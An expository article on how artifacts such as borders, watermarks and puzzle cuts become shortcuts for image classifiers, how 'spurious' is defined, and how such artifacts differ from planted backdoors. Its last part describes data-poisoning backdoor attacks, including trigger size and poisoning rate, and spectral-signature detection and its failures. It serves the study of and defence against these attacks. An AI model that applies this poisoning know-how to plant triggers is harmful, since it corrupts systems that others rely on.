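# Class-linked artifacts in image classifiers: how borders, watermarks and puzzle patterns become shortcuts, and how reliance on them is removed

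## Artifacts found in image datasets

An image classifier learns to label photographs by picking up whatever pixel patterns go along with each label in its training data, including some that have little to do with the object. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, a group of the "mountain bike" images share a grey border and a watermark. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, searched for such groups by examining what a trained classifier responded to, instead of going through the photographs one by one. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, a much extended version of that study, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) singled out the mountain-bike border, which had high values in heatmaps of the pixels that raised the classifier's score for "mountain bike".

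The border is an artifact: a visual pattern that entered the images through the way someone made or collected them.

### How a classifier learns from labelled images

The classifier in this work was VGG-16, a neural network from 2014. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function $\rho$:

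$$a_j = \rho\left(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

The numbers $a_j$ for all the neurons in one layer are that layer's activations for the image. If we use them as coordinates, each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and images that the network processes similarly lie close together. The last layer outputs one score per class, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities.

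Before training, the weights $w_{ij}$ are useless. The training procedure feeds in a batch of labelled images, measures an error that grows as the probability given to the correct labels falls, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. A feature is any property of an image that the network can compute from the pixels and use to score the labels, such as a wheel, the texture of spokes or a strip of grey along the edge. The error depends only on the labels and the scores, so if a wheel and a border both go with the label "mountain bike", weights that respond to either one will lower it.

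To see which parts of an image a trained network used, researchers compute an attribution map, a heatmap that assigns each pixel a share of the score for a class. Anders and colleagues mainly used a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score $f(\mathbf{x})$ for an image $\mathbf{x}$ and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the condition that the shares $R_p$ must satisfy:

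$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

A pixel with a large positive share supported the class, and one with a negative share counted against it. The map shows only where the evidence lay, so a person still has to judge what it was.

By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. When researchers say a model was trained on ImageNet, they usually mean a smaller benchmark from 2012, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. This benchmark, ILSVRC2012, is named after the annual competition that used it. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50 validation images and 100 test images for each class.

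### The catalogue

Anders and colleagues grouped the attribution maps within each class by similarity and inspected the groups that stood apart from the rest. On ILSVRC2012 they found these patterns:

- "Mountain bike": a grey border around the photograph, with a watermark.
- "Jigsaw puzzle": the pattern of cuts between the pieces, laid over an otherwise ordinary picture (whether this is spurious at all is debatable).
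- "Carton": a watermark in Hanzi, or Chinese characters, across the centre, and a small one in Latin letters, from the online marketplace Alibaba, at the bottom right.
- "Garbage truck": a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- "Stole": the head of the mannequin wearing the garment and, in a few images, rounded corners.
- "Laptop": the lid of the same computer, rendered digitally from the same angle on a white background, with a different print on it each time.
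- "Swimming trunks": men's upper bodies.
- "Ocarina", a small wind instrument: a coloured pattern that varies a good deal from one image to the next.

The border, the laptop lid and the rounded corners occupy roughly the same pixels in every affected image, while the mannequin heads and the torsos appear in different places. The torsos fit the word "artifact" least well, because nobody added them to the pictures and a man's torso tends to be in the frame when he wears swimming trunks. Every "stole" image with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so it is impossible to tell from those images alone whether a network responds to the corners or to that particular stole.

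A pattern can also appear in a dataset without having much effect on the network. The Alibaba watermark appears in many classes besides "carton", so it is a weak clue to an image's class. It is also small and close to the edge. ImageNet images are usually cropped to the centre before use, which keeps the central Hanzi watermark but can remove text near the edge. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives this cropping as the reason a model is unlikely to base a strategy on the text in the corner of carton images.

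Outside ImageNet, Anders and colleagues examined ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs for training diagnostic classifiers. Some of the images show colourful band-aids next to the lesion. These occur only in the largest class, "melanocytic nevus", the ordinary benign mole. The researchers fine-tuned a VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, on the skin images and found that it used the band-aids as evidence for a benign mole. The classifier might therefore label a melanoma harmless if a similar band-aid appeared beside it.

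### How the patterns get in

How researchers assembled ImageNet explains much about these artifacts. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the builders searched several image search engines for each category's name and synonyms. Since an engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, they also added related words and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A class of 1,300 images collected like this can draw heavily on a few sources, such as a shop that photographs its whole stock in the same way or a photographer who frames every picture in grey. The Hanzi watermarks on cartons probably came in this way from Chinese packaging sellers, and the laptop lids look like the catalogue of a business that prints covers.

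Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then checked every candidate image to confirm that it contained the object. The instructions encouraged them to accept cluttered or partly hidden objects for the sake of variety. In a sample of 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. However, a watermarked picture of a carton is still correctly labeled "carton", so even perfect label checking would not have removed such images.

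*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that a significant fraction of the training images for "granny smith", a green apple, carry a watermark from the picture agency iStockphoto. Several ImageNet classes contain watermarked images, but this watermark seems to be concentrated in that one. Adding it to images made classifiers report apples that were not there, but did not change the number of real apples they missed. The same work found that a model associated grid-like structures with "white shark" but not with "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". The grids are cages, presumably because people photograph white sharks from inside them. This pattern comes from a habit shared by many photographers. A clinic that puts a coloured plaster beside the moles it photographs would create a similar pattern in medical data.

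Preprocessing can also add a pattern that the original photographs do not contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network that accepted only square inputs, so they padded each picture by repeating the pixels along its edge. In aeroplane pictures, those pixels are mostly plain blue sky, and the network came to use the resulting smooth strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this reliance on padding when they looked through the heatmaps by hand.

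### Why test accuracy does not reveal them

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on images it did not see in training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but misses one that depends on a watermark if the test images also have the watermark, as they usually do. The builders of ILSVRC gathered the validation and test images with the same search strategy as the training images. ISIC 2019 had no labelled test set, so Anders and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images. Their network scored 82.15% on these, and any band-aids in them would have helped the score.

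In the same study, Anders and colleagues coloured about 20% of the images of one digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They did this for different digits and trained a separate network on each version. On test images with the same mixture of coloured and uncoloured digits, every network scored about 99%. When the researchers coloured all the test images, some networks' scores hardly changed, while others fell to about 10%, which is what a network gets if it assigns every coloured image to the digit that had the colour in training. The ordinary test scores therefore did not show which networks relied on the colour. Anders and colleagues also note that a model that successfully stops using an artifact may lose measured accuracy, because the artifact was helping it on the test images.

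The best-known natural case predates the ImageNet catalogue. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an earlier technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The network had a mean score of 72.12 out of 100 over all classes, against 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier, but on "horse" the two were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45. The network's heatmaps for horse images centred on the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier often centred on the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag.

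About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets carried such a tag. The dataset's builders had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that horse pictures in particular often had a copyright watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. The edits thus revealed a difference between two models that had scored almost equally on the benchmark. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing the tag.

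Researchers call a classifier's reliance on such artifacts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse exhibited in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's involuntary body language. The horse answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

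### Beyond VGG-16

Anders and colleagues drew up their catalogue using VGG-16, which was already an old network. A different design trained on the same photographs might have ignored some of the patterns or picked up others. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) checked this for the Chinese watermarks in *Mark My Words*, testing 20 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the transformers ViT and BEiT, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They copied 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random Chinese characters at a random place in each copy. They then measured how reliably each class output ranked the watermarked pictures above the clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

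Nearly all the networks had class outputs that were sensitive to the characters. GoogLeNet, a network from the same period as VGG-16, had as many as 285 out of 1,000. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Bykov and colleagues repeated the test with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, and got lower scores. The classes most sensitive to these were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where text belongs in the picture. This contrast is good evidence that the response to Chinese characters comes from the makeup of the training images rather than a general sensitivity to writing. The measure shows how consistently a watermark changes a score, but not by how much. For the size of the effect, Bykov and colleagues cite a separate study by Li and colleagues, in which a transparent Chinese watermark on the ImageNet validation images lowered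 accuracy by 10.6% on average.

Researchers still use watermarks to test newer image models. *SwordBench* (2026) includes a watermark test for CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The test uses ten ImageNet classes with 1,170 training images each. The experimenters add watermarks during training to make the models more sensitive to them, and evaluate only the pairs of class and watermark where the watermark text causes a large drop in accuracy. The results therefore do not show how often such models learn to rely on an artifact from photographs as collected.

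## When a feature counts as spurious

A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but a classifier should not use it. A grey border is clearly a spurious feature for the class "mountain bike", but whether the puzzle cuts on "jigsaw puzzle" images are spurious depends on how the term is defined.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other but the two are correlated by chance or because something else causes both. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Other objections were that the feature was irrelevant to the task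 (104 papers), did harm (80) or was something a human would not use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons, and many never defined the term.

### Three definitions

Under the statistical definition, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formalizes this by giving each image $x_i$ a class label $y_i$ and a spurious attribute $a_i$ that is "non-predictive" of the label. This has to mean non-predictive in some collection of images other than the training data, since a classifier would have no reason to learn an attribute that didn't predict the label in training. An ordinary test set is unsuitable because it usually contains the same artifacts. Researchers have to specify which collection they mean, but Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. Bell and Wang also point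 out that no feature predicts a label in every conceivable collection, so requiring a correlation to hold everywhere would make all features spurious.

Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it alone would not change the true label. Delzer and Bender (2026) use similar wording in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where they describe the features they want models to ignore as lacking a causal link to the target. Researchers usually cannot run experiments on a fixed dataset, but they can at least edit photographs and look at the result.

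A feature can be spurious by the causal definition but not by the statistical one. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides quite well from brightness, in any year and on new data. The relationship is still not causal, because changing the tide would not change the brightness.

Applying the causal test to images requires someone to decide the true label of each edited picture, which is easy for a cropped border and harder for other edits. The test also gives the wrong answer when any one of several parts is enough to identify an object. A picture of a mountain bike still shows a mountain bike if a bush hides just the front wheel, the back wheel or the handlebars, so testing these parts one at a time would classify each as spurious.

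Under the normative definition, a feature is spurious if the people who set the task do not want the model to use it. Anders and colleagues rely on this definition. They describe valid features as "intended or expected" and say that whether a feature counts as valid often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge. They checked by hand which ImageNet classes contained artifacts, using the class descriptions and their own "subjective human understanding of the image content".

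One of their examples shows why a statistical definition might not be enough. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female, and it used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Men in that dataset often wore collars and women rarely did. The same could well be true of many other photo collections, but that would not answer the objection, which is partly about fairness. A woman in a collared shirt would still be more likely to get the wrong label. The drawback of the normative definition is that people want different things, often without having written them down, so the same feature can be spurious for one user and acceptable to another.

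Applied to four patterns from the ImageNet catalogue, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Pattern and class | Statistical | Causal | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey border, "mountain bike" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Puzzle cuts, "jigsaw puzzle" | Probably not spurious | Not spurious, if a picture of a puzzle counts as a puzzle | Disputed |
| Bare torso, "swimming trunks" | Depends on the new images | Spurious | Depends on the use |
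| Mannequin head, "stole" | Spurious outside a narrow set of shop photographs | Spurious | Spurious for most uses |

The grey border is easy to classify as spurious. Most photographs of mountain bikes don't have one, and people put grey borders round pictures of all sorts of things. Adding or removing the border doesn't change what object a picture shows, and probably nobody would want a bicycle recogniser to respond to it.

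### The jigsaw puzzle

In the jigsaw images, the pattern of cuts lies over an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a panda. Anders and colleagues treat the pattern as an artifact and try to make the network stop using it, but they also remark that in many of these images it is the only feature that defines the class. This is hard to reconcile with treating it as an artifact, because they state that artifacts by definition appear alongside the desired features of a class. If only the cuts make the picture a jigsaw puzzle, there is no desired feature for them to appear alongside.

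The causal test also counts against calling the cuts spurious. Nobody would label a photograph of a panda "jigsaw puzzle" without the cuts, but ImageNet's annotators must have accepted such pictures with them, because the pictures are in the class.

To measure how much a network relied on an artifact, Anders and colleagues added it to validation images from all classes and counted how many the network still labelled correctly. A network that labels a teapot with a grey border "mountain bike" has made a mistake. But "jigsaw puzzle" for a panda with puzzle cuts is the label that similar pictures have in ImageNet's training data, so counting it as an error penalises the network for having learned the class. Accuracy fell steeply when the researchers added the cuts, and they attributed this to the cuts being a very clear indicator of the class.

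Their heatmaps raise the same problem. After they retrained the network to ignore the cuts, it gave less weight to the puzzle-piece shapes on a panda puzzle and more to the panda's head. They present this as a success, but a panda's head is no evidence that something is a jigsaw puzzle. A network that used the panda to recognise the puzzle would be a clearer case of Clever Hans behaviour than the original network.

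One reasonable reply is that a panda photograph with puzzle lines drawn on by software is still just a panda photograph, because a jigsaw puzzle is made of card or wood and comes apart into pieces. On this view, a classifier that cannot tell drawn cuts from real ones has missed visible features of real puzzles, such as the thickness of the pieces or the shadows in the gaps.

This reply shows that cuts alone do not make a jigsaw puzzle, but not that they are spurious. A finished cardboard puzzle photographed from directly above also differs from the picture printed on it by little except the cuts, and the shadows may not be visible at 224 × 224 pixels. If we don't count overlays as puzzles, then the overlaid images in the training set are mislabeled. The remedy would be to relabel or remove them, because a network that learns to ignore cuts will also do worse on real puzzles.

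Part of the difficulty comes from allowing only one label per image. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph from the class "tench", a kind of fish, in which a person poses with their catch. Because the classes include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", only the fish can count as relevant. A panda with puzzle cuts could reasonably be either "giant panda" or "jigsaw puzzle", but only one counts as correct when measuring accuracy.

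The jigsaw class may still contain a real artifact. Anders and colleagues describe the cutting pattern as simple enough to reproduce by blending fixed pixels into an image, which suggests that many of the pictures share one template. A network that recognised that template but failed on puzzles with differently shaped pieces would be relying on an artifact of the software that produced the images. Inserting the dataset's own pattern into images cannot distinguish such a network from one that has learned what puzzles look like, so the test would have to include other cuts, loose pieces and photographs of real puzzles.

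### Torsos and mannequins

The bare torsos in "swimming trunks" and the mannequin heads in "stole" are part of the photographed scene. Anders and colleagues found the torsos while sorting the heatmaps for "swimming trunks" into 32 groups. The two most distinctive groups contained pictures of trunks with no artifact, and the third contained the torsos. In the researchers' view, a man's upper body should not indicate this class "in any way".

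They are right under the causal definition, because a man who puts on a shirt is still wearing swimming trunks. But unlike borders and bicycles, bare chests and trunks share a cause. People take off their shirts and put on trunks to swim, so new photographs from beaches and pools will show the same correlation. A classifier that relies on bare chests will fail on a shop's picture of folded trunks, or on a shirtless man in jeans.

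A classifier can even be right to use such a feature if accuracy is all that matters. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which two correlated features each predict the label imperfectly. The best possible classifier for such data may give some weight to the feature they call the shortcut. They therefore measure how far a model's use of that feature exceeds the best classifier's, instead of treating all use of it as a fault. A classifier that takes torsos into account might be better than one that ignores them for searching holiday photographs, though a clothes shop would have more reason to object to it.

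The mannequin head is less useful. Replacing it with a person's head doesn't change the stole, so the mannequin head is spurious under the causal definition. Shops also dress mannequins in many other garments, so the correlation between mannequin heads and stoles is unlikely to hold in a wider collection of shop photographs. A network that relied on the head might classify a scarf or cape on a mannequin as a stole.

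Removing such context is also riskier than removing a border. A border carries no information about the scene, so a network can ignore it without losing useful information. A torso shows where on the body a garment sits, which may help distinguish trunks from other clothes. Whether the torso is spurious is a separate question from whether a network should ignore it completely or only learn not to depend on it.

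### Where other researchers draw the line

One common approach is to count a feature as spurious if it is not part of the object. In 2022, Singla and Feizi, who had people label features of ImageNet classes as core or spurious, noticed that flowers often appear in pictures of insects. According to Bell and Wang, Singla and Feizi judged the flowers spurious because a flower is not part of the "object definition" of an insect. Other researchers make a similar assumption when they treat the background as irrelevant, for instance in a dataset that tests whether models can tell waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the background.

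This rule is easier for annotators to apply than asking what users want. Under it, the border, the torso and the mannequin head are spurious. But it gives an odd result for a jigsaw puzzle that fills the frame, because the printed panda then also counts as part of the object.

The rule also does not cover every feature that researchers object to. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people classify solid objects by shape. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. The skin is part of the cat, but researchers object that the network gives it too much weight relative to the cat's shape.

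Hermann and colleagues describe core features as the "defining" features of a domain, but in their artificial datasets the core feature is just the one that predicts the label better. They also note that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" often suggests a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models pick up easily. The same word can therefore mean different things in different papers. Delzer and Bender list several more names for much the same problem, including "simplicity bias" and "Clever Hans", and complain that each group of researchers mostly cites its own members.

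### A formal definition and its limits

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics before turning to their main subject, the effect of the training procedure on shortcuts. They consider tasks with two classes. A feature is a function $V$ that assigns each image one of two values, such as "border" and "no border". Let $Y$ be the true label. Then $V$ is a core feature if, for every pair of images $X_i$ and $X_j$,

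$$V(X_i) = V(X_j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Y(X_i) = Y(X_j).$$

A core feature thus splits the images exactly as the labels do. "Has a frame and two wheels" is not a core feature for mountain bikes, because road bikes have these too and some photographs show only one wheel. The true label is itself a core feature, so one always exists in theory, but it need not correspond to anything we could point to in a picture.

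Their definition of a shortcut compares two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using a trained model $f$. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the set of image pairs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$ the set of pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. For each set, Li and colleagues compute

$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)} \,\middle|\, (X_i,X_j) \in \Omega_k\right], \qquad k \in \{\alpha, \beta\},$$

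where $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not. The feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha(f) < S_\beta(f)$, and the size of the bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

Suppose a model predicts "mountain bike" if and only if an image has a border. Let $\alpha$ be the border and $\beta$ the core feature. Two images of mountain bikes, one with a border and one without, have the same label but get different predictions, so $S_\alpha = 0 - 1 = -1$. An image of a mountain bike and an image of a teapot, both with borders, have different labels but get the same prediction, so $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. For a model that always predicts correctly, both scores are 0 and there is no bias.

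In their introduction, Li and colleagues state that core features are unique and shortcuts are ubiquitous, and cite a theorem for each claim. The theorem they cite for uniqueness instead proves that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. In the proof, if two images differ in the core feature, their labels differ, so the score for the core feature cannot be below 0. If they agree in it, their labels agree, so the score for the other feature cannot be above 0.

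The definition makes a core feature unique only in a limited sense. Any two core features must split the images in the same way, but they can be different visual patterns, and Li and colleagues allow that a dataset may contain several. The definition also depends on which images it covers. If every mountain bike image in the collection had a border and no other image did, the border would itself be a core feature. The collection has to include mountain bikes without borders or teapots with them to rule this out. The formal definition therefore has the same gap as the statistical one, because someone must choose the images.

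According to the ubiquity theorem, if a core feature exists and the model is right on some images and wrong on others, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. Li and colleagues prove this by using the model's own output as the feature. Wherever the model errs, its output disagrees with the label, which makes the output a shortcut by their definition. So the theorem does not show that an imperfect model must rely on a border, a watermark or anything else in the image.

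Under this definition, a model can have a shortcut even when it relies on nothing in the image. For a classifier that answers "not a mountain bike" to every picture, the border gets $S_\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$, which gives a bias of one half, although the border has no effect on the output. A coin flip attached to each image would get the same score. Even a model that is right 90% of the time in both classes, with errors unrelated to the coin, would have a bias of 0.18 towards the coin. The formula does not separate reliance on a feature from ordinary mistakes. It also leaves out ease of learning, which Li and colleagues name as one of the two characteristics that all accounts of shortcuts share.

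The formula also could not settle the jigsaw case, because it takes the true label $Y$ as given, and people disagree about whether a panda with puzzle cuts is a jigsaw puzzle.

### A working definition

Each definition therefore depends at some point on what the label means. From here on, a core feature is part of the meaning of the class label, and a spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning. The people who set the task decide what the label means, through the class description and the examples they accept. Editing an image is usually the best way to check a doubtful feature, and testing on images from other sources shows how much trouble the feature is likely to cause. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut only when a trained model uses it to predict the label.

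By this standard the border, the torso and the mannequin head are all spurious, although a user might reasonably tolerate the torso. Puzzle cuts are a core feature of "jigsaw puzzle", at least as ImageNet's annotators applied the label. If accuracy falls when someone adds cuts to other pictures, that is therefore not evidence of Clever Hans behaviour unless the network also fails to recognise puzzles cut in other ways.

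## How natural artifacts differ from planted backdoors

Photographers put grey borders round their mountain-bike pictures without meaning to mislead a classifier, whereas a backdoor attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to training images for that purpose. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An attacker who can alter a small fraction of the training set, typically around 1%, adds the trigger to those images and in most cases changes their labels to a target class. A developer then trains a network on the altered set in the ordinary way. The attack succeeds if the network assigns new images with the trigger to the target class, while its accuracy on other images stays about the same. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

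A trigger can be as small as one pixel. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one attack, they coloured a single pixel grey in pictures of planes and labelled the pictures "bird". With 250 altered images, the network misclassified about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 92–93%, the same as a network trained on clean data.

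A natural artifact usually appears in correctly labelled images of one or a few classes. A photograph with a grey border and the label "mountain bike" also shows a mountain bike, so the network has core features to learn from. When an image of a frog has a planted patch and the label "airplane", only the patch connects it with airplanes. Anders and colleagues infer that a backdoor makes a network override the valid features in an image, while a natural artifact has a much weaker influence. They also point out that the planted images are usually gone from the dataset after training, whereas images with natural artifacts remain and can be examined.

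### An outlier score for planted images

Tran and colleagues devised a method for finding planted images, which they named the spectral signature. They first train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the activations $a(x_i)$ of all the images $x_i$ with that label, usually from one of the last layers, and compute the mean $\hat{a}$. They then find the direction $v$ along which the activations vary most. Each image gets the score

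$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat{a}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

which is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. They delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The idea is that an attack leaves two groups of images under one label, a large genuine group and a small planted one. If the groups have different mean activations, the gap between them adds variance along the line that joins the two means. A wide enough gap makes this line close to the direction of greatest variance, and the planted images, being the minority, lie furthest from the overall mean. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups if

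$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the means of the genuine and planted groups, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the planted share of the images with that label, which must be below one half. The condition requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart at a planted share of 5%, and about 5 apart at 25%. The score may also work with a narrower gap, because the inequality is sufficient for success but not necessary.

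The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to pixels, since photographs vary too much in other ways. It worked on activations because training strengthens any signal that helps predict the label, and the trigger predicts it very well. Adding the planted planes to the "bird" images raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

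*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still uses the score, applying it to models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. But the method depends on the gap between the groups. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the score on planted images whose activations were close to those of the target class, and it found none of them for most class pairs.

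### The same patch in two datasets

Anders and colleagues used this score to compare planted and natural patterns. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 with the same 3×3-pixel patch in a fixed position. In the version that imitated a natural artifact, they added the patch to 25% of the airplane images and left the labels unchanged. In the backdoor version, they added it to 10% of all training images and relabeled them all as "airplane". They trained a simple convolutional network on each version and computed the outlier scores.

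The scores were judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the patch scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC was a perfect 1.0 for the backdoor but only slightly above 0.5, or chance, for the imitation artifact.

Their explanation is based on what else the images show. In many of the relabelled images, the patch is the only evidence for "airplane" and has to outweigh the frog or truck in the picture. The network therefore has to respond strongly to the patch, and this response dominates the variation among the images labelled "airplane". In the other version, every patched image also shows an airplane. The network could classify all of them correctly without using the patch, so it has less need to give patched and unpatched airplanes different activations.

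The inequality supports this account. The guarantee is easier to meet with 25% patched images than with the 5% in Tran and colleagues' attack, so the score didn't fail for lack of patched images. Its failure at 25% implies that the two means were less than about five standard deviations apart.

Anders and colleagues stress that the score detects unusual images, not the patch itself. A frog labelled as an airplane might stand out even without a patch. They did not test mislabelled images without the patch, so it is unclear how much of the perfect result came from the patch and how much from the mislabelling.

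The planted backdoor also involved more patched images. It patched a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, which is 5,000 images, while the imitation of a natural artifact patched 1,250. The planted images would make up roughly half of everything labelled "airplane". The mean of two equally large groups lies midway between them, so both should get similar outlier scores, which makes a perfect AUC surprising. Both networks were also weak, classifying only 49.1% and 46.6% of unpatched images correctly. Anders and colleagues did not report whether the first network used the patch. Some of their networks for coloured digits had barely learned the colour, and an outlier score cannot detect a patch that the network ignores.

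The experiment shows that a method that detects a pattern in relabelled images can miss the same pattern in correctly labelled ones. Natural artifacts can still be detected, and Anders and colleagues went on to find many of them using attribution maps.

### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that there is any general difference to detect. Their argument has three premises:

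1. Every trigger is a feature, because "has a red square in the corner" is a property of an image just as "has cat ears" is.
2. Statistical methods for finding corrupted data rely on knowing how the genuine data are distributed, for example that they follow something like a bell curve. Researchers have almost no formal description of this kind for photographs.
3. Without one, nothing marks out a red square from a hat, a background or any other feature that goes with a label.

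Researchers have concluded that every method for detecting backdoors must assume something about the attack or the data. Spectral signature detection assumes that planted images form a separate group among the activations. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, and others that training on planted images does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Each can fail when its assumption is false.

Khaddaj and colleagues give three examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to predict "cat". The altered photographs are at least somewhat plausible, and it is hard to say why a detector should flag a cat in a hat. In the second, the training data is unchanged, but pasting a small tennis ball into a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis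 ball". In the third, from earlier work on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals and objects made networks more likely to classify them as deer.

The hat is the most persuasive of these examples, because hats have nothing to do with the meaning of "cat". A tennis ball is a core feature of the class "tennis ball", so a picture with one pasted in could reasonably have two labels, much like the panda with puzzle cuts. Antlers are also part of what people mean by "deer", even if many deer have none. So a person who knows what the labels mean can tell these cases from a grey border. But the argument is about algorithms that receive only pixels and labels, without that knowledge.

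The argument is consistent with the result of Anders and colleagues. The perfect AUC shows that one assumption, that the activations contain a separate group, held for one set of relabelled images. It failed when the labels were correct.

### Feature strength

As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they measure a network's output on an image as a margin: the score for the image's label minus the highest score for any other label. For a planted image, "the label" means the one the attacker gave it. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on images with feature $\phi$, for networks trained on exactly $k$ images that have the feature. The image being scored is always left out of training. The strength of the feature is

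$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

or the gain in output from one more training image with the feature.

To see how this behaves for a trigger, they put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and relabeled them all as a single class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The number of planted images in each half varied by chance, so the researchers could group the networks by this number and compare their outputs. As the number grew, the margin rose steadily on planted images but stayed flat on clean ones.

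This definition makes Anders and colleagues' explanation measurable. A network that has never seen a red square will still label a frog "frog" when the square is added, so the margin for the attacker's label starts low and has a long way to rise. But the network can probably recognise a mountain bike inside a border even if it was never trained on bordered photographs, so the margin for "mountain bike" starts high and more bordered examples should add little to it. The border would therefore have low strength, although it might still mislead the network when someone adds it to a picture of a teapot.

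Strength also depends on how many examples of a feature the network already has. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a trigger in 5% of the images, relabelled those images, and trained networks on random halves of the dataset. The trigger worked very well, but its measured strength was close to zero because the networks already had so many examples that one more made no difference. Ranking images by their estimated contribution to the trigger's strength gave an AUC of only 60.9%. With random subsets of 30% instead, the trigger's measured strength was much higher and the AUC rose to 99.3%. In the other seven settings, the AUC was at least 97%.

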